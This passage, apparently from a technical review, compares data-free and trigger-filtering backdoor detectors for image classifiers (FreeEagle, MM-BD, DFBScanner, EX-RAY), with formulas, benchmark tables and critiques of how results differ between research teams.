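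Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 whether they started from noise or from clean images, but they tested only ten backdoored and ten clean models. They also report an AUC of 0.92 on 40 models, half of which had backdoors planted without changing any training labels. The patterns found from noise often resembled the trigger, though sometimes in another colour or position. The method is thus close to trigger reconstruction, but its search optimises neuron activity instead of misclassification, and the verdict depends only on the logits.

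### FreeEagle: probing the later layers

People who upload models to public repositories often supply no clean images, so Fu, Zhang and colleagues also developed a data-free method, described in *FREEEAGLE* (2023). They found that the noise-based TrojanNet Detector worked poorly on label-specific backdoors and on small networks. Their own detector generates internal features instead of images.

They divide the network into a feature extractor and a classifier part, placing the split around the middle of small networks and at about the tenth layer of large ones. The "classifier part" of a 50-layer network thus contains most of its layers. For each class c, the defender searches for features z that this part, called h, assigns to c with confidence:

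$$z_c=\arg\min_{z}\ \ell\big(c,h(z)\big)+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_2$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and the second term keeps the features small. If the preceding layer can output only positive numbers or zero, the search respects that limit. The defender repeats the search from another random start and averages the two results.

She then feeds z_c back into the classifier part and records the probability P_ck that it gives each other class k. Fu and colleagues assume that a backdoor makes the classifier part favour the trigger's features over those of the victim class. It should therefore give the target class slightly more probability than other wrong classes, even when the trigger is absent. The difference can be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001. For each of the n classes, the defender computes the average

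$$v_k=\frac1n\sum_{c\ne k}P_{ck}$$

and looks for an outlier by comparing the largest average with the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃:

$$M=\frac{\max_k v_k-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

A large M suggests a backdoor, but so can an unusually small one. In CIFAR10 models, the cat and dog classes resemble each other, so one of them has a high average even without a backdoor. A weak backdoor adds another high average, which widens the gap between the quartiles and lowers M. Fu and colleagues give an example in which M is 0.96 for a clean model, 3.68 for one backdoored model and 0.40 for another. They therefore measure how far M is from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

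The main advantage over Neural Cleanse is that one search per class covers every pair of victim and target class. For 43 traffic signs, 43 searches yield probabilities for 1,806 pairs. Fu and colleagues also made their label-specific backdoors stricter than those used to test litmus patterns. They added the trigger to training images from other classes and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn to ignore the trigger on those images.

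The figures below are the percentages of backdoored models detected, with thresholds set to keep the false alarm rate at or below about 5 per cent. All the triggers are patches.

| Models | Backdoor | FreeEagle | Noise-based TrojanNet Detector | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, GoogLeNet | Universal | 99 | 23 | 100 | 56 |
| | Label-specific | 89 | 19 | 21 | 43 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | Universal | 99 | 76 | 75 | 67 |
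| | Label-specific | 74 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| CIFAR10, VGG-16 | Universal | 98 | 0 | 90 | 37 |
| | Label-specific | 71 | 0 | 7 | 56 |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | Universal | 97 | 5 | 83 | 71 |
| | Label-specific | 78 | 4 | 23 | 35 |

FreeEagle outperforms Neural Cleanse modestly on universal patches and by a very large margin on label-specific ones. Neural Cleanse searched only for patterns that work on all classes, so its failure on label-specific backdoors was predictable. That search took ten hours per traffic-sign model, while FreeEagle took about 18 minutes. Searching every pair of victim and target classes would have been impractical, because with 42 victim classes per target, Neural Cleanse would have needed more than two weeks per model.

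Reconstruction can take far less than those ten hours. Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models in under seven minutes on the same type of graphics card. They used a smaller network and one clean image per class, which probably explains much of the difference. Claims that a detector is many times faster than Neural Cleanse depend heavily on such choices.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the noise-based TrojanNet Detector does better on ResNet-50 because a search can recover better images from deeper networks. This is at least partly consistent with the original results, since the examples Wang, Zhang and colleagues show for this version come from ResNet-50 models. A method that generates internal features avoids the need to recover images.

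The thresholds in the table are specific to each dataset, network and type of backdoor, which a defender would not know in advance. With a single threshold for all the models, including those with blended images and photo filters as triggers, FreeEagle caught 65 per cent of the backdoors, lower than any of its figures in the table, and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 28 per cent and the noise-based TrojanNet Detector 11 per cent, each with 5 per cent false alarms. FreeEagle needs no clean images, but setting the threshold required labelled reference models.

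FreeEagle works less well when there are few classes, because quartiles of only ten numbers don't reliably identify outliers. It also struggles with models trained without data augmentation (random flips, crops and similar changes to the training images). An attacker can also hide the backdoor in the early layers by training the feature extractor to turn triggered images into features of the target class, then training the remaining layers on clean data only. When the attacker split the model between these two parts at the same layer as the defender, FreeEagle caught only 44 per cent of the traffic-sign models, but the attack's success rate at such an early split was only about 5 per cent. When the attacker split the model near the output, the attack worked well and FreeEagle still caught 87 per cent.

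### MM-BD: how confident can the network become?

Wang, Xiang and colleagues wanted a test that, unlike Neural Cleanse and MNTD, makes no assumption about the trigger's form. Their detector, MM-BD, measures the largest lead that each class can achieve over its rivals on any valid image at all:

$$r_c=\max_{x}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

where g_c is the logit for class c. This is the maximum margin. The defender starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts the pixels to increase the margin, and keeps the best result. The search has no mask and no clean images, and the image it finds doesn't have to look like anything.

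The reasoning starts from how a network learns a trigger. Ordinary features vary from image to image, since birds come in many species and poses, but the same trigger recurs in every poisoned image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to it, so that the target class's logit can rise unusually high while the others fall. They illustrate this with a linear model. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least τ, that x is a clean image of the victim class s, and that adding the trigger v moves it to the target class t. If w_c is the weight vector of class c, then

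$$(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ \ge\ \tau,\qquad (w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ \ge\ 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the victim class and then supply a full margin for the target, so the trigger alone contributes at least twice the margin. This makes the idea plausible but does not prove it, because the inequality only sets a minimum for the target class, which a clean class could exceed. If the backdoor has one victim class, the inequality also guarantees the target a lead over that class only.

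To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, the defender fits a probability distribution, such as a gamma distribution, to the margins of the other classes. If H₀(r) is the share of this distribution below r, and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

She reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. The exponent is needed because the largest of many numbers will often look extreme. If the largest margin exceeds 99.9 per cent of the fitted distribution, p is about 0.009 with ten classes, which counts as a backdoor, but 0.18 with 200 classes, which does not. Neural Cleanse does not correct for the number of classes.

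MM-BD derives its threshold from the model's own classes, so it needs neither clean images nor labelled models. In its designers' tests on four datasets, it was reasonably well calibrated, wrongly flagging seven of 100 clean models, compared with the five expected from its threshold.

The table gives results on CIFAR10, with 30 models of each kind. In each pair of figures, the first is for backdoors with one victim class and the second is for backdoors affecting all classes. A backdoored model counts as detected only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

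| Detector | Clean models passed (%) | Patch (%) | Blended patch (%) | One changed pixel (%) | Faint chessboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 87 | 90 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 87 / 90 |
| Neural Cleanse | 57 | 93 / 97 | 37 / 33 | 57 / 37 | 67 / 100 |
| ABS | 93 | 47 / 97 | 80 / 90 | 67 / 80 | 27 / 67 |
| MNTD | 73 | 83 / 83 | 77 / 87 | 10 / 7 | 77 / 60 |
| TrojanNet Detector, with images | 50 | 20 / 33 | 40 / 57 | 47 / 83 | 10 / 27 |

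MM-BD does about as well as Neural Cleanse on patch triggers and is much more consistent across other types. Neural Cleanse had only ten clean images per class, which may explain some of its false alarms. But Wang, Xiang and colleagues chose the best thresholds for the competing methods and kept their own threshold fixed. MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

The TrojanNet Detector's results are far below what its designers reported. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to its assumptions about the trigger's shape and colour. But the detector represents a trigger as a mask and a pattern, just as Neural Cleanse does, and Neural Cleanse caught nearly all the patches. Differences in architecture, thresholds or implementation seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

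MM-BD depends on overfitting, so it misses backdoors that the network has learned only weakly. Against an attack that leaves training labels unchanged, it caught all ten models when the trigger worked 94 per cent of the time, six when it worked 65 per cent of the time, and one when it worked 11 per cent of the time. It also did less well on three-dimensional point clouds, where it caught seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. Clean point-cloud models often have natural triggers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced training sets can also cause false alarms, because the network overfits to its largest classes.

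Some newer attacks evade MM-BD more thoroughly. Yu, Yin and colleagues, who designed HTell, tested two that make the trigger's effect less uniform. One keeps the internal features of triggered images close to those of clean ones, and the other uses different triggers for different groups of images. MM-BD caught five of the 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged ten of 88 clean ones, while HTell caught 87 and wrongly flagged three. MM-BD's low detection rate fits the designers' explanation, since a network is less likely to overfit to a trigger that varies.

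### DFBScanner: no inputs at all

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, DFBScanner. Like MM-BD and FreeEagle, it needs no clean images, but it also never runs the model. It reads the weights and biases of the final layer, so it is weight analysis rather than a probe.

The final layer computes the logit for class t as w_t·f(x) + b_t, where f(x) are the image's features. When training on a poisoned image x̂ with target t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's weights is

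$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-1)\,f(\hat x)$$

where p_t is the probability the model gives the target class. Since p_t is below 1, each training step adds a small multiple of the triggered image's features to w_t, and the bias rises in the same way. Yu, Fang and colleagues expect the target's row of weights to end up different from the others.

How it differs varies. In some models the target's weights were larger on average. In a ResNet-18 whose trigger was a blended image, the bias had risen instead, and in others only the tails of the distribution had changed. The researchers therefore compute up to 62 indicators for each class, including the mean, variance and length of its weight vector, and choose a useful subset for each architecture and dataset. They average the chosen indicators to get one score per class. The list of scores, s, is then compared with the average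 list for clean models, s̄:

$$\cos(s,\bar s)=\frac{s\cdot\bar s}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert\bar s\rVert}$$

A similarity below a threshold indicates a backdoor, and the class with the highest score is the suspected target.

On a test set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97.2 per cent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1.0 per cent of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model without a graphics card. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, false alarms rose to 4.2 per cent. An older method that uses only the average weight caught 64.1 per cent on the smaller set, with 11.4 per cent false alarms. DFBScanner also detected all 120 models in which every class had a different target. These should be difficult for MM-BD, which looks for one class that stands out.

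Yu, Fang and colleagues used another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds. Detection hardly changed when they left a random half of the attack types out of this set, so the method doesn't need to have seen each attack. But it needs clean models for the same classes and architecture. As an alternative, they searched for outliers in a pool of models for the same task. They added up to three backdoored models per architecture and dataset to pools of clean ones, and caught at least 51 of the 54 backdoored models with at most one false alarm among 382 clean models. This works only if the defender has many comparable models, most of them clean.

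DFBScanner does worse on networks with several fully connected layers at the end, which can spread the change a backdoor makes over more than one layer. It caught only 66 per cent of the backdoors in one such network, a small one trained on CIFAR10. An attacker can also evade it simply by training a clean model, freezing its final layer and planting the backdoor in the other layers. Against this attack, DFBScanner caught 11.7 per cent of the backdoors in CIFAR10 models and 2.5 per cent of those in traffic-sign models. The evasion lowers accuracy on clean images by between two and three percentage points, and attack success by eight or nine points.

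Freezing every layer of the head should defeat HTell completely, because HTell tests only the head, which would be identical to a clean model's. Yu, Fang and colleagues expect this to defeat FreeEagle as well. But Fu and colleagues had already tested FreeEagle against a similar attack near the output, and it still detected most of the backdoored models, presumably because it starts from a much earlier layer.

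### The same detectors in other researchers' tests

Yu, Fang and colleagues also ran the earlier detectors. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of backdoored models caught and the second is the percentage of clean models wrongly flagged. The MM-BD team's figures are averages over ten types of backdoor on CIFAR10.

| Detector | Its own designers | FreeEagle team | MM-BD team | DFBScanner team |
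|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 of 6 caught, no false alarms | 28 / 5 | 69 / 43 | 45 / 14 |
| TrojanNet Detector, with images | 96 / 1 | not run | 33 / 50 | not run |
| TrojanNet Detector, from noise | AUC 0.99 | 11 / 5 | not run | 22 / 10 |
| FreeEagle | 65 / 4 | 65 / 4 | not run | 38 / 12 |
| MM-BD | 91 / 13 | not run | 91 / 13 | 39 / 21 |

Every detector did much worse when another team ran it. FreeEagle and MM-BD beat Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, in their designers' tests, but Neural Cleanse caught more backdoors than either in the DFBScanner team's tests. The two data-free methods were at a disadvantage there because only Neural Cleanse had access to the training data. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons run by a team that had designed none of the three methods, and it doesn't support the claim that data-free probes are more accurate.

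The mix of attacks explains part of the decline. The DFBScanner team used ten kinds of backdoor, several with triggers that warp the image or vary with the input, and Neural Cleanse did well only on patches. But the decline also occurs on simple attacks. In its designers' tests, MM-BD caught all 30 ResNet-18 models that were trained on CIFAR10 and backdoored with a universal patch. Yu, Yin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR10, using eight different patches, and MM-BD caught a quarter of the models. The two teams may have trained their networks differently, which would affect how much the networks overfit.

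The HTell and DFBScanner papers, which share several researchers, report very different results for the noise-based TrojanNet Detector. Both papers use 280 backdoored and 44 clean models with 200 classes, but the detector caught 26.8 per cent of the backdoors in one and 0.7 per cent in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. The two sets of models may contain different attacks, though neither paper explains the difference. HTell's and DFBScanner's own near-perfect scores come from these same benchmarks, and no other team's results appear alongside them.

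## Symmetric feature differencing in EX-RAY

The natural triggers that cause false alarms in trigger reconstruction change a model's prediction because they contain real features of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean ImageNet classifier. A 25-by-25-pixel patch, stamped in the corner of hummingbird photographs, makes the model classify 78 per cent of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak.

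EX-RAY is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It takes the triggers that ABS, Neural Cleanse or another scanner has reconstructed and discards those that look natural. It complements trigger reconstruction but can't replace it, because if the scanner misses a backdoor, EX-RAY has nothing to examine. The CVPR 2022 version by Liu, Shen and colleagues, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, adds more models and more kinds of attack.

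### Why size is not enough

Every classifier has natural triggers if the patch is allowed to be large enough. Covering 80 per cent of any photograph with a picture of a junco will very likely make a model classify it as a junco. Scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse rely on planted triggers being smaller than natural ones, but in the second TrojAI round they often weren't.

Some classes in that round were nearly identical. In one clean model, two traffic sign classes were both blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a small pattern resembling the symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. The planted polygon triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner must accept patterns of up to 3,200 pixels to find the largest triggers, and Liu and colleagues report that ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models at that setting.

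The difference also matters to a user who wants to repair a model, because retraining removes an arbitrary association more easily than a real resemblance between two classes. Liu and colleagues retrained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR10 models to ignore their reconstructed triggers. In the backdoored models, the average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the average size rose only from 26 to 60 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

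### Finding the features that separate two classes

A natural trigger should change the same features that normally separate the victim class from the target class, whereas a planted trigger should change different ones, because the attacker has taught the model to associate the target class with something unrelated to it. EX-RAY tests this by identifying the features the trigger changes and the features that separate the two classes, then measuring how much they overlap.

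EX-RAY compares activity in a hidden layer. Comparing pixels would not work, because the same object can appear in different places and reconstructed triggers usually look like noise. EX-RAY splits the network F into two parts, so that F(x) = h(g(x)). The first part, g, turns an image into feature maps, each of which records where one feature occurs in the image. The second part, h, turns the feature maps into a classification. In most of the experiments, the split is at the second-to-last convolutional layer.

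Take one image x_v of the victim class V and one image x_t of the target class T. The mask M has one entry per feature map, which is 1 if the two images exchange that map and 0 if they keep their own. It has to satisfy two constraints:

$$h\big(M\cdot g(x_v)+(1-M)\cdot g(x_t)\big)=V$$

$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_v)+M\cdot g(x_t)\big)=T$$

In the first line, the target image receives the selected features of the victim image, and the model must classify the result as the victim class. In the second, the victim image receives the target's features, and the model must classify the result as the target class. Exchanging every feature map meets both conditions if the model classifies both original images correctly, so a solution exists. EX-RAY searches for the smallest set of feature maps that meets them, a process called symmetric feature differencing.

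Liu and colleagues explain why the mask has to be small using the example of a face recogniser and two people who differ only in their noses. Exchanging the noses swaps the model's answers. Exchanging both noses and mouths also swaps them, but the mouths are unnecessary and so do not belong in the mask. They take this reasoning from a counterfactual account of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would occur with the first and would not occur without it.

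A layer with 512 feature maps has 2⁵¹² possible masks, far too many to try. EX-RAY therefore lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means mixing the two images' feature maps half and half. It can then use gradients to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_i M_i+w_1\,CE_1+w_2\,CE_2$$

The first term is the size of the mask. CE₁ and CE₂ are the cross-entropy losses for the two constraints, and their weights, w₁ and w₂, change during the search. While CE₁ is above a threshold α, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.1, w₁ is large and the optimiser works mainly to meet the first constraint. Once CE₁ falls below α, w₁ becomes small and the optimiser works mainly to shrink the mask. The weight w₂ works the same way. The search starts with every mask entry at 1, where the exchange is complete, and then removes as much of the mask as the constraints allow.

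A mask computed from only two images could reflect quirks of those images, so EX-RAY computes it from two sets of images. Ten images from each class form 100 possible pairs. To save time, EX-RAY shuffles both sets, pairs the images one to one, and sums the loss over the ten pairs. When it compares victim images with copies that carry the trigger, it pairs each image with its own copy.

### Comparing the two masks

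For each reconstructed trigger t, EX-RAY computes two masks. M₁ separates images of the victim class from images of the target class. M₂ separates images of the victim class from the same images with the trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i\min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})\;>\;\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

The left side measures how much the masks overlap, and the right side is a fraction β of the smaller mask, where β is normally 0.8.

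Suppose a layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the first two maps separate the classes. If M₂ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Both masks sum to 2, so the overlap must exceed 1.6 for the trigger to count as natural, which it does. If M₂ is instead (0, 0.1, 1, 0.9, 0), the overlap is only 0.1, and the trigger counts as planted.

Because the test uses the smaller of the two masks, a trigger can count as natural even if it contains only some of the features that separate the classes. This suits a patch showing just a junco's eyes and beak. The rule is riskier in the other direction, because a planted trigger that changes all the separating features and many others would also pass as natural.

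With few clean images and an imperfect search, two masks for similar features may still overlap little. EX-RAY therefore also checks whether each mask can do the other's job. Let X_V and X_T be the two sets of images, X_V + t the victim images with the trigger, and Acc the share of images that the model assigns to the stated class. The check requires

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Acc}\big(h(M_2\cdot g(X_V)+(1-M_2)\cdot g(X_T)),\,V\big)&>\gamma\\
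\mathrm{Acc}\big(h(M_2\cdot g(X_T)+(1-M_2)\cdot g(X_V)),\,T\big)&>\gamma\\
\mathrm{Acc}\big(h(M_1\cdot g(X_V)+(1-M_1)\cdot g(X_V+t)),\,V\big)&>\gamma\\
\mathrm{Acc}\big(h(M_1\cdot g(X_V+t)+(1-M_1)\cdot g(X_V)),\,T\big)&>\gamma
\end{aligned}$$

with γ set at 0.8. The first two lines use the trigger's mask to swap the victim and target classes. The last two use the classes' mask to switch the trigger's effect on and off. If all four exchanges work on more than 80 per cent of the images, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural despite the small overlap. It reports a backdoor if at least one of the model's reconstructed triggers fails to qualify as natural.

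On the round 2 models with polygon triggers, the check lowered the number of false positives from 33 to 19 and the number of backdoors caught from 206 to 198. It improved accuracy in all six TrojAI tests, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points.

### Why one direction is not enough

The first constraint brings the victim class's own features into the mask. The second looks for the fewest target features that turn victim images into the target class. Liu and colleagues argue that the second constraint is not enough on its own because a trigger can cause misclassification in two ways. It may add features of the target class, or it may suppress features of the victim class until the target class scores highest. A natural trigger that works by suppression has little in common with a mask of strong target features, so without the first constraint EX-RAY would wrongly classify it as planted.

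They illustrate this with a clean model from round 3, for which ABS found a natural trigger resembling the symbol at the centre of the target sign. The one-sided masks for the classes and for the trigger shared one entry, while the symmetric masks shared many.

Symmetric differencing helped less over whole collections of models than this example suggests. It was more accurate than the better of the two one-sided versions in every TrojAI test, but only by 0.4 to 5 percentage points. The argument predicts that it should flag fewer clean models than the version with only the second constraint, and it did in rounds 3 and 4. On round 2 polygons, however, both versions flagged 19 clean models, and the gain came from catching more backdoored models (198 versus 157).

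### Results on TrojAI models

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with and without EX-RAY on the training sets of TrojAI rounds 2 to 4. EX-RAY does not learn from labelled models, so it can use these sets for testing. Half of the models were clean, and the backdoored ones had either a polygon or a photo filter as the trigger. The table treats the two kinds of trigger separately but uses the same clean models for both. Each pair of figures gives the result without and with EX-RAY:

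| Models | Backdoored / clean | Backdoors caught | False positives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 276 / 552 | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71 → 88 |
| Round 2, filters | 276 / 552 | 260 → 204 | 293 → 32 | 63 → 87 |
| Round 3, polygons | 252 / 504 | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 70 → 87 |
| Round 3, filters | 252 / 504 | 213 → 149 | 334 → 39 | 53 → 81 |
| Round 4, polygons | 143 / 504 | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 44 → 86 |
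| Round 4, filters | 361 / 504 | 331 → 242 | 376 → 46 | 53 → 81 |

EX-RAY removes 78 to 91 per cent of the false positives. On a further 24 ImageNet models, it removed all seven false positives and kept all seven true detections. On the TrojAI models, it also discarded 15 to 30 per cent of the backdoors that ABS had found, though Liu and colleagues describe this loss as small.

If ten of 1,000 models in a repository have backdoors, ABS would catch about nine of them and raise about 390 false alarms at the round 2 polygon rates. With EX-RAY added, it would catch about seven and raise 34 false alarms. A user who must investigate every alarm would probably prefer to add EX-RAY, but one who most needs to avoid missing a backdoor might prefer ABS alone.

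The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because clean models outnumber backdoored ones in every row. If both kinds counted equally, accuracy on round 2 polygons would rise from 76 to 84 per cent instead of from 71 to 88. The researchers also set ABS's limits on trigger size high, so that it would miss few backdoors and leave EX-RAY many natural triggers to remove. With tighter limits, ABS alone would have raised fewer false alarms.

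The hidden test models offer a better comparison, since the competition's organisers ran the detectors themselves:

| Test set | AUC, ABS alone | AUC, with EX-RAY | Cross-entropy, ABS alone | Cross-entropy, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.736 | 0.892 | 0.685 | 0.324 |
| Round 3 | 0.822 | 0.900 | 0.541 | 0.323 |
| Round 4 | 0.549 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.322 |

When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, these results ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3, and all three met the programme's goal for cross-entropy. The results are close to those of a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time and always assigns 90 per cent confidence to its answer, which would have a cross-entropy of 0.325.

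EX-RAY's gain was largest in round 4, where the organisers supplied two to five clean images instead of the earlier 10 to 20. With so few images, a scanner can easily find a meaningless pattern that changes the classification of all of them. EX-RAY helped least in round 3, where adversarial training had made natural triggers rarer.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from EX-RAY, because reported results for ABS alone vary. Shen and colleagues, whose team shares many members with the EX-RAY team, report leaderboard AUCs for ABS of only 0.53, 0.56 and 0.48 in these rounds. The EX-RAY team also tuned the combined detector's settings on the training sets before submitting it, as the competition allowed.

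EX-RAY takes about 12 seconds per trigger and 95 seconds per model, in addition to the 337 seconds that ABS needs. On round 2 polygons, splitting the network at the middle layer left 215 true detections and 54 false positives, while splitting it at the last convolutional layer left 141 and 6. Near the output, the features of an image with any working trigger probably have to resemble those of the target class, so EX-RAY dismisses more planted triggers as natural.

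### Simpler comparisons of features

A more direct test based on the same reasoning as EX-RAY would measure the distance between the internal features of images with a trigger and those of the target class. This distance should be smaller for a natural trigger, because images with one should produce features like those of the target class. However, Liu and colleagues found that the distance was 0.74 for a natural trigger and 0.59 for a planted one. They explain that this measure gives every feature equal importance, including those that play no part in the classification.

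Attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, could in principle correct this. The researchers used four of them to select the most important 10 per cent of neurons and measured the distance on those alone. With DeepLift, one of the four, the distances for the same two models were 0.22 and 0.21, still too close to tell the models apart. A neuron can be important for recognising both classes, whereas EX-RAY selects the features that distinguish one class from the other.

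The table compares EX-RAY with some of these alternatives, applied to the same triggers from ABS. The random forest is a classifier trained on half the models, using distances and logits. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Round 2, polygons | Round 2, filters | Round 3, polygons | Round 3, filters | Round 4, polygons | Round 4, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all neurons | 78 | 70 | 80 | 68 | 68 | 57 |
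| Random forest | 81 | 78 | 82 | 72 | 58 | 56 |
| DeepLift | 84 | 87 | 80 | 68 | 83 | 76 |
| Occlusion | 85 | 86 | 81 | 68 | 83 | 75 |
| EX-RAY | 88 | 87 | 87 | 81 | 86 | 81 |

EX-RAY is the most accurate method in all six columns, but its lead over the best attribution method varies widely. DeepLift is half a percentage point behind on round 2 filters and 13 points behind on round 3 filters, where it caught 78 of 252 backdoors and EX-RAY caught 149. These results suggest that exchanging features is a more dependable way to find the ones that matter, though much of the improvement over ABS comes from filtering its triggers with any reasonable comparison.

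### Other scanners as the source of triggers

EX-RAY can also filter triggers from other scanners. Liu and colleagues tested this on round 2 models with polygon triggers, using Neural Cleanse and two versions of a scanner from another competition team, SRI. One SRI version judges a model directly from its reconstructed triggers, and the other uses a trained classifier. The preprint's text and table give different accuracies for Neural Cleanse, so the figures below are recalculated from the counts in the table:

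| Scanner | Backdoored / clean | Backdoors caught | False positives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 252 / 552 | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 | 49.8 → 75.4 |
| SRI, triggers only | 252 / 552 | 164 → 112 | 272 → 97 | 55.2 → 70.5 |
| SRI, trained classifier | 146 / 158 | 120 → 119 | 17 → 9 | 85.9 → 88.2 |

The number of backdoored models in the first two rows may be wrong. Round 2 had 276 with polygon triggers, and the table's printed accuracies fit that number. Using 276 lowers both Neural Cleanse accuracies by about two points, to 48.3 and 73.2, and hardly changes the gain.

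EX-RAY helps most when the scanner raises many false alarms. The trained SRI classifier raised only 17, so EX-RAY had few to remove. With Neural Cleanse, EX-RAY removed 78 per cent of the false alarms but also 29 per cent of the correct detections, so the combination caught fewer than half of the backdoored models. Liu and colleagues therefore advise setting the scanner to miss as few backdoors as possible and relying on EX-RAY to remove the false alarms.

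### Triggers that cover much of the image

Dividing the work this way makes it possible to look for large triggers, and Liu and colleagues tested several attacks that use them. In a composite attack, the trigger consists of ordinary features from another class, such as a butterfly in a picture of a cat. In a reflection attack, the trigger is a second image that appears to be reflected in glass. A hidden-trigger attack slightly alters training images of the target class so that they produce the same internal features as the trigger, which itself never appears during training.

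Reconstruction can approximate such triggers if it is allowed to change enough pixels, but it then finds natural triggers in almost every model. In the preprint's test of composite attacks, Liu and colleagues let ABS change up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 image. ABS detected all five backdoored models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY kept the five detections and reduced the false positives to four.

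The CVPR version has more backdoored models. It allows ABS the best size limit for each test and gives the combined detector a fixed, larger one:

| Attack | Models tested | ABS accuracy (%) | ABS with EX-RAY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR10, faces | 58–70 | 83–88 |
| Reflection | CIFAR10, ImageNet | 55–68 | 80–85 |
| Hidden trigger | ImageNet | 68 | 85 |
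| Warping | CIFAR10 | not reported | 83 |
| Trigger varies by image | CIFAR10 | not reported | 88 |

EX-RAY can only discard triggers, yet the combined detector also catches more backdoors than ABS alone, because the larger size limit lets ABS reconstruct triggers that it previously rejected. The comparison is not entirely even, since the limit was half of the image for composite attacks, a quarter for reflection attacks and an eighth for the last two, and a defender would not know which attack to expect. Each row is also based on few models. The warping test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, although its printed counts add up to 41.

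One of the face recognisers with such a trigger identified the elder George Bush correctly, but classified him as his son when Barbara Bush was also in the picture. ABS reconstructed a noisy pattern from this model and a similarly meaningless one from a clean model. EX-RAY could tell the patterns apart because the one from the clean model changed a subset of the features that separate father from son, while the one from the backdoored model changed different features.

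Liu and colleagues also ran four other detectors on CIFAR10 models with composite and reflection backdoors. One was the meta-classifier MNTD. DeepInspect reconstructs triggers with a generative network, and TABOR and NeuronInspect use techniques for explaining a model's answers. Each test had 20 backdoored and 20 clean models:

| Detector | Composite: caught | Composite: false positives | Reflection: caught | Reflection: false positives |
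|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| NeuronInspect | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TABOR | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 17 | 3 | 18 | 4 |

DeepInspect flags almost every model, while NeuronInspect and TABOR flag almost none, even though the researchers chose the best threshold for each. Only MNTD comes close to EX-RAY, and only on composite attacks, where MNTD classified 29 of the 40 models correctly and EX-RAY classified 34. MNTD's reference models contain random patches and patterns, so neither attack resembles what MNTD was trained on.

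Accuracy here also depends on the source of the triggers. On these two attacks, Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY was 75 and 68 per cent accurate, and K-Arm with EX-RAY was 75 and 73 per cent accurate. EX-RAY improved both scanners, but neither reached the 85 per cent ABS achieved.

### Where EX-RAY fails

Liu and colleagues examined one false positive and one false negative. In the false positive, two classes of traffic sign looked alike, even in their central symbols. Almost any small disturbance could move an image from one class to the other, and ABS found one that had nothing to do with the real difference between the classes. EX-RAY therefore found little overlap and reported a backdoor. This limits the method on nearly identical classes, where natural triggers are most common.

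In the missed backdoor, one of the victim and target classes had a white border and the other a red one, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon. The trigger shared a feature with the real difference between the classes, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

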